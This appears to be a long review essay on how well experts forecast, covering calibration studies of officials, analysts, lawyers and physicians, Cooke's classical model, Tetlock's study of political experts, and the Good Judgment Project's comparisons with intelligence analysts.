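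A forecaster who knows nothing about next year's stock market can still give a calibrated range, though a very wide one, based on how much returns have varied in the past. The executives' ranges were too narrow because they claimed to know more than that, so the market's unpredictability doesn't excuse their miscalibration.

Jeffrey Friedman (2025) studied nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners, who made more than 60,000 probability judgments about international affairs. They were badly overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. The Canadian analysts, who work in the same field, were much better calibrated. But they discussed their forecasts with colleagues and had to defend them to a manager, while the officials answered survey questions alone and off the job.

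### Securities analysts with narrow portfolios

Securities analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, are one of the few professions in which researchers can measure how specialized each person is, by counting the companies and industries they cover. Michael Clement (1999) compared analysts' errors with those of other analysts who forecast the same company's earnings in the same year, so that covering companies with predictable earnings gave no advantage. Analysts who followed fewer companies and fewer industries had smaller errors, as did those who had more experience and those who worked at larger firms.

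This is evidence that narrow specialization improves accuracy, but it doesn't measure calibration, because an earnings forecast is a single number, such as $2.10 a share, with no probability or range attached. An analyst could be more accurate than rivals and still be far too confident, as the information-technology professionals were.

It's also unclear how much of the advantage comes from specialization. An analyst with ten companies can give each one twice as much time as an analyst with twenty, even if all twenty are in the same industry. The number of industries an analyst covers is a better measure of specialization, though employers may give different portfolios to different kinds of analysts. The benefit of experience is also disputed. In 1999, John Jacob, Thomas Lys and Margaret Neale found that it disappeared once they allowed for how well analysts suited the companies they covered.

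### When feedback explains the results

The best-known explanation for these differences is that experts become reliable only in certain environments. James Shanteau proposed a version of it in 1992. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had spent much of his career promoting expert intuition, found that they largely agreed about it. Kahneman and Klein's conditions resemble those of Larrick and Feiler but add repeated opportunities to learn. The task must be predictable because a cue that predicts an outcome one year and not the next will mislead people who learned it.

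Mellers and colleagues count meteorologists, bridge players and racetrack bookmakers among the professionals who are well calibrated in such environments. For inaccurate predictions, they cite parole officers, judges, investment managers and politicians.

The professions in this section fit the account only partly.

| Forecasters | When they learn the outcome | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| US rain forecasters | Within days, for every forecast | Good, with some bias |
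| Physicians judging pneumonia | Often only if they order an X-ray | Poor, probabilities too high |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Within about a year, but agencies seldom keep score | Good, somewhat underconfident |
| Lawyers | When the case ends | Poor, overconfident |
| Finance chiefs | When the forecast period ends | Very poor, ranges too narrow |

Rain forecasters and physicians best fit the idea that calibration depends on frequent feedback, but there is some support within meteorology too. Seasonal forecasters get only a few results a year, and Wilks's *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* found that US seasonal climate forecasts had very little skill and were strongly biased towards cool and dry conditions. However, Wilks relates the bias to 1995–98 being warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 baseline period, a shift in the base rate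 that made past experience misleading.

The Canadian intelligence analysts are a serious problem for the account. Shanteau had put intelligence analysts among the professions in which experts perform badly, and the Canadians' feedback was slow and unsystematic, yet they were well calibrated. Mandel and Barnes suggest accountability as an explanation. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and to officials who may be skeptical, whereas experts in academic studies know their answers will be anonymous. Laboratory studies have found that people who must justify their judgments process information more deeply and are less overconfident. Review by managers and colleagues is also a kind of feedback, even if it comes before the outcome, so accountability and feedback are hard to separate here.

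Lawyers and finance chiefs remain overconfident even though they learn their results clearly, if not quickly. Feedback may still explain calibration, because a lawyer finds out whether a case succeeded but not whether 70% was the right probability for it. To learn that, lawyers would need to write down their probabilities and compare them with the results of many cases. This explanation seems right, but it means that feedback on outcomes is not enough and forecasters need feedback on their probabilities.

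Incentives also affect calibration. A lawyer may need to sound confident to win a client, and Mandel and Barnes point out that clients care more about the result of a case than the forecast. Physicians have reason to err on one side, since missing pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (2008) found that physicians forecasting patient survival treated overestimates and underestimates as if one were worse than the other. But the physicians' private beliefs were also poorly calibrated, so incentives can't explain everything. The Weather Channel's avoidance of 50% is the clearest case of an incentive harming calibration, because its forecasters had excellent feedback.

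Finally, weather forecasters and physicians face different questions. Rain is common, and decades of local records give a forecaster the base rate for any date. Pneumonia is uncommon among people with coughs, so a physician who starts from how typical the symptoms look will overestimate its probability. Some of the calibration attributed to practice with feedback may therefore come from good records. Without studies that give the same professionals questions with different base rates and different feedback, we can't say how much.

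### Cooke's classical model

One response is to test which experts are calibrated. Roger Cooke's classical model, from his 1991 book, does this for risk assessments where data are scarce, such as those for nuclear plants, volcanoes and foodborne disease. Experts give ranges for the quantities a client wants to know. They also answer calibration questions about quantities in their own field whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn.

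Each expert's score has two parts. One is statistical accuracy, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities and five of the true values fall outside them. A calibrated expert would miss about one, and would miss five or more only about 0.16% of the time, so this expert's score would be close to zero. (Cooke's test is a little more complicated, because it also checks whether the true values fall evenly on both sides of the expert's middle estimates.)

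The other part is informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The model multiplies the two parts to get each expert's score, gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold, and combines the others' judgments in proportion to their scores. With a suitable threshold, the combined score is a proper scoring rule in the long run.

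In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of 320 peer-nominated experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the usual cutoff for rejecting the hypothesis that an expert is calibrated. About a third were below 0.0001. Still, 25 of the 33 studies had at least one expert with acceptable accuracy.

Passing is weak evidence of good calibration. Each expert answers only a limited number of calibration questions, so a poorly calibrated person can easily pass. The true share of well-calibrated experts is therefore probably below the 29% who passed.

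Giving more weight to the experts who scored well produced a better combined score than two methods that ignored performance in 26 of the 33 studies. That comparison favors the model because it used the same questions to choose the weights and to judge the result. When researchers chose the weights on some questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting still beat equal weighting. Most of the data come from people who use the model professionally, so outside replication would be useful.

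These studies rarely include novices, so they mostly show how well specialists do, not whether specialization helps. A 1988 study by Cooke and two colleagues is an exception. Experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well on questions outside their field, but the experienced ones did much better on questions within it. Scores on general almanac questions didn't predict scores in the field. These results are more favorable to specialists than those from the experiment with psychology graduate students, who were no better calibrated in their own subject. However, the 1988 study compared people with different amounts of working experience rather than the same people on two subjects.

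Clients can't easily avoid testing experts by asking them to pick the best among themselves. In the few studies that tried this, experts' rankings of one another were negatively correlated with their test scores. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cite them worked about as well as weighting them equally.

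## Tetlock's long survey of political experts

Cooke's method scores experts on quantities from their own field. Political experts seldom face such a test, because their predictions are usually vague and nobody records them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began recording experts' forecasts in the mid-1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts forecast about as well outside their specialties as inside them. They did slightly better than chance, although people often summarize the book as showing that they did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

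### How the study worked

Tetlock recruited 284 professionals from universities, government and think tanks. They typically had doctorates, and on average they had worked in their specialties for more than 12 years. Many were wary of taking part, so he promised them anonymity.

Questions usually had three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the examples of whether a government will lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and whether economic growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Forecasters rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10, so ratings of 7, 2 and 1 meant 70%, 20% and 10%. The forecasts mainly looked one, three or five years ahead, and Tetlock collected and checked them over almost 20 years. He scored calibration and discrimination separately.

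Published counts of the forecasts vary. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000 predictions, and Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”* gives 28,000. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), a magazine article by David Epstein reposted on A Medley of Potpourri, gives 82,361 probability estimates. This larger figure almost certainly counts every probability separately. At three probabilities per question, it implies about 27,450 answered questions, and the total could reach 29,000 if some questions had only two outcomes.

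Either way, each expert answered about 100 questions. That is too few to say much about one person's calibration, but enough to compare groups.

### Inside and outside their own fields

Experts answered questions about their own specialty and about parts of the world outside it. Tetlock called them "dilettantes" when they forecast outside their field, though they were still well-informed professionals. As in the experiment with psychology graduate students, the specialists and non-specialists being compared were the same kinds of people.

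The experts did no better than the dilettantes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later wrote in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024) that experts in their own domains struggled to outperform "trespassers from other fields". Neither years of experience nor access to classified information, which some participants had, made a difference.

Specialists did worse than dilettantes in one respect. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, forecasters in general gave too high a probability to change and too low a probability to things staying the same, and experts made this mistake more than dilettantes did.

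Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when political experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. This is poor calibration, but better than that of the NATO officials in Friedman's study. Collins concludes that subject knowledge raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

Some people did forecast consistently well. LeCompte reports that those who did better on short-range questions also did better on long-range ones and on questions outside their specialty. This suggests that forecasting skill depends more on the forecaster than on the subject.

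In his book, Tetlock concluded that "we reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly" (quoted in Menand, *Everybody's an Expert*). He saw no reason to think that leading political scientists were better at reading a developing situation than journalists or attentive readers of the *New York Times*.

Psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did much worse than both the experts and the dilettantes, whose results were close to each other. This suggests that accuracy rises quickly with a little knowledge and then levels off. But the undergraduates were also younger and less educated than the professionals, so we can't attribute the whole gap to knowledge of politics.

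### Chance, base rates and statistical models

The "chimp" in the book is a strategy of giving each of the three outcomes the same probability, about 33%. Isegoria, quoting Menand's review, reports that the experts were worse than the chimp on calibration. If we count all three probabilities for each question, experts can beat the chimp only on discrimination, not on calibration. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens every time, so the base rate of the listed outcomes is one-third, and the chimp is perfectly calibrated, like any base-rate forecaster.

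Suppose that things stay the same 60% of the time, and that a change in each direction happens 20% of the time. We can compare the chimp with a forecaster who knows these frequencies and with an expert who expects too much change. (The scores are rounded, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

| Forecast (no change, up, down) | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
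| Chimp: 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Past frequencies: 60%, 20%, 20% | 0 | 0.036 | 0.222 | 0.187 |
| Expert: 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.222 | 0.207 |

The hypothetical expert beats the chimp overall but is worse calibrated, and loses to someone who only looked up how often things stayed the same. The real experts did roughly the same. They barely beat the chimp, and Collins reports that they lost to simple rules that predicted the recent past would continue. They lost by much more to statistical models that predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables.

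LeCompte gives a slightly more favorable account, in which the average forecaster beat or tied some of the simpler rules. In the 2024 paper, Tetlock and his co-authors say that experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Forecasts also got worse further into the future. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that it was hard to beat chance at five years out.

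The undergraduates scored worse than the "chimp," Tetlock's baseline of assigning equal probability to every possible outcome. Forecasters who know little but give confident answers will easily score below this baseline, even if they are not wrong more often than chance.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

Specialization and experience didn't separate good forecasters from bad ones, so Tetlock looked for something that did. The best predictor was how people thought. In the book's first chapter, reprinted in Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he writes that good and bad forecasters didn't cluster by political party or academic school.

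Tetlock borrowed the labels "fox" and "hedgehog" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from an ancient Greek line saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog applies one main theory, such as faith in free markets or in coming environmental collapse, to everything. A fox draws on many partial ideas and expects them to conflict. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes foxes as people who often said "maybe" and often used words like "although" and "however" in their explanations.

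Tetlock placed experts on a scale from hedgehog to fox, with most somewhere between the two ends. Hedgehogs scored high on need for closure, a preference for settled answers over ambiguity, and foxes scored low.

Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs on both short-range and long-range questions, whether they were experts or dilettantes. Tetlock tried rescoring the forecasts in many ways that favored hedgehogs, such as giving credit for near misses or extra credit for bold predictions that came true. LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap. But even the most foxlike experts lost badly to the statistical models.

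When Tetlock averaged the forecasts within each group, the hedgehogs' average was about as accurate as the foxes'. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs hold different theories, so their errors go in different directions and partly cancel out. As a group, they seem to have known about as much as the foxes, but individual hedgehogs were less accurate because they trusted one theory too much. So someone who has to consult hedgehogs would do well to consult several who disagree.

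Tetlock also measured how much people changed their minds after learning whether their forecasts were right. He used their earlier answers to calculate how much they should have revised their probabilities under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of the required revision and hedgehogs 19%. After a correct one, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

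Suppose an expert is 60% sure of a theory, and Bayes' rule requires a drop of 20 points after a failure and a rise of 20 points after a success. The required changes would vary in real cases. After one of each, a fox will have dropped about 12 points and risen about 12, returning to 60%. A hedgehog will have dropped about 4 points and risen about 16, ending at 72%, although the evidence was balanced. Experience can therefore make a hedgehog more confident even when, on balance, it doesn't support the theory.

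This may be part of the reason hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields. LeCompte gives two explanations. One is that a rigid theory goes further wrong the further ahead someone projects it. The other is that hedgehogs become less flexible as they learn more, because they use their knowledge to defend the theory. In the 2014 paper, experts with a high need for closure were especially likely to exaggerate how far they beat chance on these forecasts. Hedgehogs also overpredicted change more than foxes did.

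Foxes were more prone than other experts to overestimate probabilities when a question was split into detailed scenarios. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the possibilities into scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities for the simple question correctly added up to 1, but those for the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1 again, they didn't get back to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

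LeCompte notes that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that the effect was stronger for experts than for dilettantes and stronger for scenarios of change. An expert on a country can imagine more ways for its government to fall than an outsider can, and each one seems to add a little to the probability the expert assigns. This could explain why specialists overpredicted change without assuming vanity or ideology.

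### Objections to the study

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but argued in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock's choice of questions made experts look worse than they are. Tetlock tried not to bother experts too often with "dumb questions", which excluded many questions on which experts agree. Caplan concluded that the results show experts are overconfident about controversial questions, not about the core of their subject. He added in Econlib (2007) that the answer categories made random guessing look better, because a guesser choosing among three sensible ranges for growth can't make an absurd forecast such as a million percent.

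Caplan seems right about the comparison with chance, and the hard-easy effect also supports his view. The economist Robin Hanson replied under the first post that Caplan's idea was a fine hypothesis that someone should test. However, Caplan's objection weakens the comparison between experts and dilettantes much less. Easier questions would raise the dilettantes' scores too, since an educated outsider usually knows what the experts in a field agree on. Question difficulty also can't explain the gap between foxes and hedgehogs, which remained after Tetlock adjusted for it.

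Caplan also complains that Tetlock says too little about the undergraduates. They were the only laypeople in a major comparison, and they did far worse than the experts, so the book doesn't support the idea that the public's guesses are as good as an expert's. Tetlock agrees with at least part of this. British politicians cited his findings during the Brexit debate as a reason to ignore experts, which he called a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*. Collins accepts Caplan's point about the undergraduates but thinks experts should be compared with the simple extrapolation rule, which anyone can use, rather than with the chimp or the students, and by that standard the experts still did badly.

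Another objection is that the participants may not represent specialists in general. They commented on politics for a living or advised people who did, and the media prefer confident commentators. Tetlock found that the forecasters who appeared most in the media were also more overconfident, so a sample with many public figures could contain more hedgehogs than the profession does. Some of the hedgehogs complained that he had picked the wrong experts. He replied that no other characteristic of the group explained the results, and that the wish to attract attention was unrelated both to being a hedgehog and to accuracy. His data cover only the characteristics he measured and exclude specialists who would never agree to take part, but those specialists would have to gain much more from their knowledge than the participants did to change the main result.

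The most serious limitation is that the experts were not practiced forecasters. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, note that the experts lacked rewards for accuracy, training in using probabilities, practice, and quick, clear feedback. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock later helped to run, tried to supply these. Unlike the Canadian intelligence analysts, Tetlock's experts also had nothing at stake. Collins suggests that they probably gave many answers without much thought, but he also asks why they weren't better in their own fields, where they should already have had considered views.

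Tetlock's study gives good evidence that subject knowledge alone, beyond the level of a well-read professional, does little to improve political forecasts. It can't show how well the same specialists would have forecast with practice and feedback. It also doesn't show that knowledge is useless, because the dilettantes knew a lot too.

### Checking the 25-year forecasts

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked small groups of forecasters about events up to 25 years ahead. The last of these could not be scored until 2022, and the 2024 paper reports the results. One set of questions was about which countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, with a test explosion as proof. Another, from 1997 only, was about which countries' borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

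The groups were very small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Specialists were those who had worked or written on the subject: four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 for nuclear weapons, and nine for borders. The average scores, over horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years, were:

| Questions | Forecasters | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.078 | 0.034 |
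| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.076 | 0.057 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.128 | 0.097 |
| Borders | Others | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.128 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the others, almost entirely because their discrimination was twice as high. The border specialists had no advantage. The others did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Calibration was close to perfect in all four rows, which is surprising given the overconfidence reported in the book. But the events were rare and 65% of all forecasts were zero, which left little room for a large calibration error.

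The nuclear result differs from the 2005 study in another way. Everyone overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons, but the specialists overestimated by less. On borders, both groups expected too little change, although the error was statistically significant only for the five-year forecasts.

Both groups also beat the base rate on borders, and the specialists beat it by a wide margin on nuclear weapons. These results are better than they may seem, because Tetlock and colleagues based the base-rate forecast on the actual frequencies for 1988 to 2022, which nobody could have known in advance.

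One possible reason for the difference between the two subjects is that nuclear programs are slow and need equipment that specialists know how to watch for, whereas borders often change because of wars and political collapses. Accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast on the border questions as forecasts looked further ahead. But the nuclear result rests on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, some of which count more than once because Tetlock asked about them in both years and at several horizons. A specialist who was merely more worried about those three countries would look very skilled.

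Tetlock and his co-authors tested how much the specialists' lead depended on luck by hypothetically changing the outcomes. The lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

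## Geopolitical forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament in which researchers could give forecasters the training, practice and feedback that Tetlock's political experts had lacked. The results are strong evidence that practiced generalists can be well calibrated about world politics, but the evidence that they beat specialists is much weaker than people often claim.

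### How the Good Judgment Project worked

IARPA had five research groups forecast the same events and scored them on accuracy. More than 25,000 people made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers launched one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project. After two years it was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

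One question asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012. IARPA chose questions that would have a clear answer, generally within a year, and left out events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

The project recruited forecasters through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth, and didn't select them for expertise on the questions. About a quarter had doctorates, and 83% were men. Moore and colleagues report that most spent several hours a week on the task, although the pay was only $150 to $250 a year and didn't depend on accuracy. Forecasters could update their probabilities at any time, and they saw new scores and rankings each time a question closed. They also chose which questions to answer. Those who worked alone got the median score of others in the same condition on any question they skipped,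 so they had an incentive to answer only when they expected to beat the median.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to take a one-hour training course or not. The course taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates, use statistical models where they could, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. It included a quiz in which they stated their confidence in each answer and then learned how they had done.

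Mellers et al. (2014) name a third influence on accuracy, "tracking", which was not randomly assigned. Each year the project put its superforecasters, the top 2%, together in elite teams. Some had probably reached the top partly by luck, so we would expect their scores to slip the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions, which is good evidence of skill. But the elite teams also shared more information and held more discussions than ordinary teams, so we can't tell how much of the later accuracy came from the forecasters themselves and how much from working in those teams.

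### Weighting forecasts and making them more extreme

The project submitted one combined forecast per question, and much of its success came from how it combined individual forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe one method, which keeps the most recent 72% of forecasts, gives more weight to people who update often, and then pushes the result towards 0 or 1.

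The last step corrects the average, which tends to be underconfident even when the individual forecasters are well calibrated. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, each finds a different piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had all three would multiply the odds and get 343 to 27, or about 93%, but the average of the three forecasts is still 70%. If all three had read the same article, 70% would be right. The size of the correction should therefore depend on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

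Atanasov and Himmelstein use a constant of 1.5, which turns a 70% forecast into 78% in the formula that Mandel and Barnes applied to the Canadian analysts' forecasts.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* includes quotations reporting that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and rival universities by 30% to 70%. These figures describe combined forecasts, so they are weak evidence of how well a typical member did.

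### Calibration over three years

Moore and colleagues studied 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. They left out the superforecasters' data from the second and third years, so their results describe ordinary members. They measured overconfidence as researchers do in quizzes, by the probability each person gave to the outcome that person thought most likely.

On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, a gap of about 2 points (the paper's abstract gives 3). Their confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached, so they seem to have known how much new information was improving their forecasts.

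The most confident forecasts were the worst calibrated. People said they were completely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of these came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. Overconfidence was greatest early in a question's life, when there was the most time for something to go wrong.

The experimental groups differed as follows:

| Group | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence, in points |
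|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training reduced overconfidence mainly by lowering confidence, while teamwork did so mainly by raising accuracy. One hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted the whole forecasting year. The only statistically clear differences are between untrained people working alone and trained people, whether alone or in teams, so the apparent benefit of training within teams could be due to chance.

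Moore and colleagues compare their tournament forecasters, whose Brier score was 0.14 in the last week of each question, with meteorologists, who scored 0.13 for next-day rain. The calibration figures are more impressive than this comparison, which is not very informative because the Brier score's uncertainty term differs between rain and politics.

It isn't obvious why these forecasters were well calibrated. The group was well calibrated from the outset, and people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first, even though they had plenty of feedback, the usual explanation for good calibration. Even people working alone without training were only about 4 points overconfident, compared with an average of 9 in a review of earlier studies. Moore and colleagues suspect it helped that forecasters knew they would be scored and felt accountable to the researchers and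 to one another, which is consistent with what Mandel and Barnes proposed for the Canadian analysts.

Short horizons may also partly explain the volunteers' good calibration. Moore and colleagues put the overconfidence of the experts in Tetlock's 2005 survey at 12 points on average, but at over 20 for long-range forecasts in their own fields and about 3 for short-range forecasts outside them. The tournament questions stayed open for 114 days on average. The volunteers were about as well calibrated as Tetlock's experts were on short-range forecasts outside their fields, where the experts did best, and nobody tested the volunteers on questions five years out. Easy questions can't explain the volunteers' calibration, because IARPA had excluded them.

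### What accurate forecasters had in common

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied what distinguished the better forecasters among 743 people who made at least 30 predictions over the tournament's first two years. They adjusted Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions each person chose. Everyone had taken tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge before the tournament.

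| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Reasoning ability | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Seeing oneself as a fox | 0.09 |
| Number of questions answered | −0.07 |

Political knowledge mattered as much as reasoning ability, and it still helped after the researchers controlled for reasoning, training and teamwork. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people. The knowledge tests had 35 and 50 true-or-false items on subjects ranging from the border between Azerbaijan and Armenia to foreign investment in India. They measured how well people followed world affairs, and a specialist on one country might have done badly on them.

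The strongest predictor of accuracy was effort, measured by how often people updated their forecasts. When the researchers scored only each person's first forecast on a question, frequent updaters did no better than others, so their advantage came mainly from keeping up with events. Knowledgeable people also updated more, which explains part of their advantage, though the causation could run the other way if keen forecasters learn more about politics as they forecast.

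Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy here. However, people classified themselves by answering a single question, and few may see themselves as hedgehogs for the reasons Tetlock used to classify people.

Moore and colleagues asked forecasters to rate their own expertise on every question they answered. The ratings were not strongly related to calibration, accuracy or Brier score. This was not because everyone claimed to be an expert. In the second year, forecasters placed themselves in one of five equal groups, from least to most expert, and their average was 2.44, whereas accurate ratings would average 3. Forecasters seem to have had a good sense of how likely they were to be right, but little idea of how their knowledge compared with other people's.

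Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 20 papers on how to spot good forecasters and grouped the measures into five kinds, ranked roughly from strongest to weakest. Past accuracy comes first, followed by agreement with the consensus of other forecasters, behavior such as updating forecasts, and tests of ability and thinking style. Expertise comes last, whether judged by knowledge tests, résumés or self-ratings.

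### Does accuracy carry from one topic to another?

Himmelstein and colleagues (2021) write in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that a good forecaster might know the subject, reason well about probability, do both, or have a separate skill.

The tournament data suggest that forecasting skill is general. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed. Over the next 174 questions, the gap between the groups averaged more than half a standard deviation. They also sorted the questions by region (the eurozone, Latin America, China and so on), by format and by how long they stayed open. People who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for a large share of the differences between forecasters.

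A single factor could reflect effort rather than a talent for forecasting. Effort was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and someone who reads the news every day will do better on every region than someone who doesn't. All the questions concerned politics and economics, so these results can't show that a person who forecasts elections well would forecast drug trials well. The analysis could also easily miss the advantage of real specialists, because the project recruited few people for their expertise. If ten experts on China did better only on questions about China, their results would barely change a factor calculated from 743 people.

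The number of questions each person answered is a rough test of whether a narrow range helps. People who picked fewer questions were hardly more accurate than people who answered nearly all of them, even though the rules encouraged them to pick subjects they knew. But people who answered many questions may also have put in more effort, which helps accuracy and could be offsetting a benefit of specializing.

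### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read secret material. Many people have repeated the claim. In 2017 Mellers and colleagues wrote that superforecasters had outperformed US analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions, citing a paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager of the program, and his colleagues. Goldstein and colleagues compared the project with analysts, but they didn't test superforecasters separately.

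*Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, by Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, explains the study. The study covered 139 questions between the fall of 2013 and the early summer of 2014. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market inside the intelligence community. According to Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), it had thousands of participants, several hundred of them regular, who traded with play points. The project's forecasts came from a pool of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with better past accuracy, more expertise and better test results, and then made the combined forecast more extreme.

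The pool's Brier score was 0.15, about 35% better than the analysts' market, which scored 0.23. But the project also ran a prediction market for its own volunteers, and *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb, 2022) notes that the two markets did about equally well. Volunteers trading on public information therefore matched analysts who had access to secret information. The volunteers did better only when the researchers pooled their forecasts statistically, and a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

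Leech and Yagudin infer that much of the 35% gap came from the method of combining forecasts, and that pooling the analysts' forecasts the same way would have closed much of it. This seems likely. Tim Oliver, commenting on their review, objected that the volunteers were also paid, that analysts may trust secret information too much, and that nobody has separated these effects. However, the volunteers' market did no better than the analysts' market, which is fairly good evidence against both of his explanations if the volunteers in that market had similar pay and no secret information.

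The scoring may also have favored the pool. The project averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question was open, which is not a proper scoring rule when a question can close early. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days unless an event happens, and the event has a 10% chance of happening on the first day and no chance after that. The first day's forecast determines the whole score if the event happens, but only a hundredth of it otherwise. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore say 92% on the first day instead of 10%. Real questions are much less extreme, but the rule still rewards people for overstating the chance of events that would end a question early. Members of the pool had this incentive, while traders in both markets had a different scoring rule.

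A representative of Good Judgment confirmed to Yagudin that the study had no pool of superforecasters alone. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler compare them with the analysts indirectly. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the weighted pool that had beaten the analysts the year before. So superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts' market too. But the two comparisons come from different years with different questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the market and the pool were equally accurate. The superforecasters were also volunteers picked for accuracy, while the analysts were not.

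### Generalists against specialists

The analysts in the market may not have been specialists on the questions they answered. Christian Ruhl, who has written on forecasting in intelligence, replied to the Arb review that an expert on politics in the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the ruble. Analysts chose their own questions, so they may have stuck to what they knew or picked other topics for a change. Mandel (2019) notes in *Too soon to tell* that the participants were a small, self-selected subset of all analysts. So even a clear win over this market wouldn't show that generalists beat specialists, and Leech agreed that the study was little evidence either way.

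A better test would need the help of U.S. intelligence agencies. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that these agencies have struggled to make crowd forecasts a regular part of their analysis.

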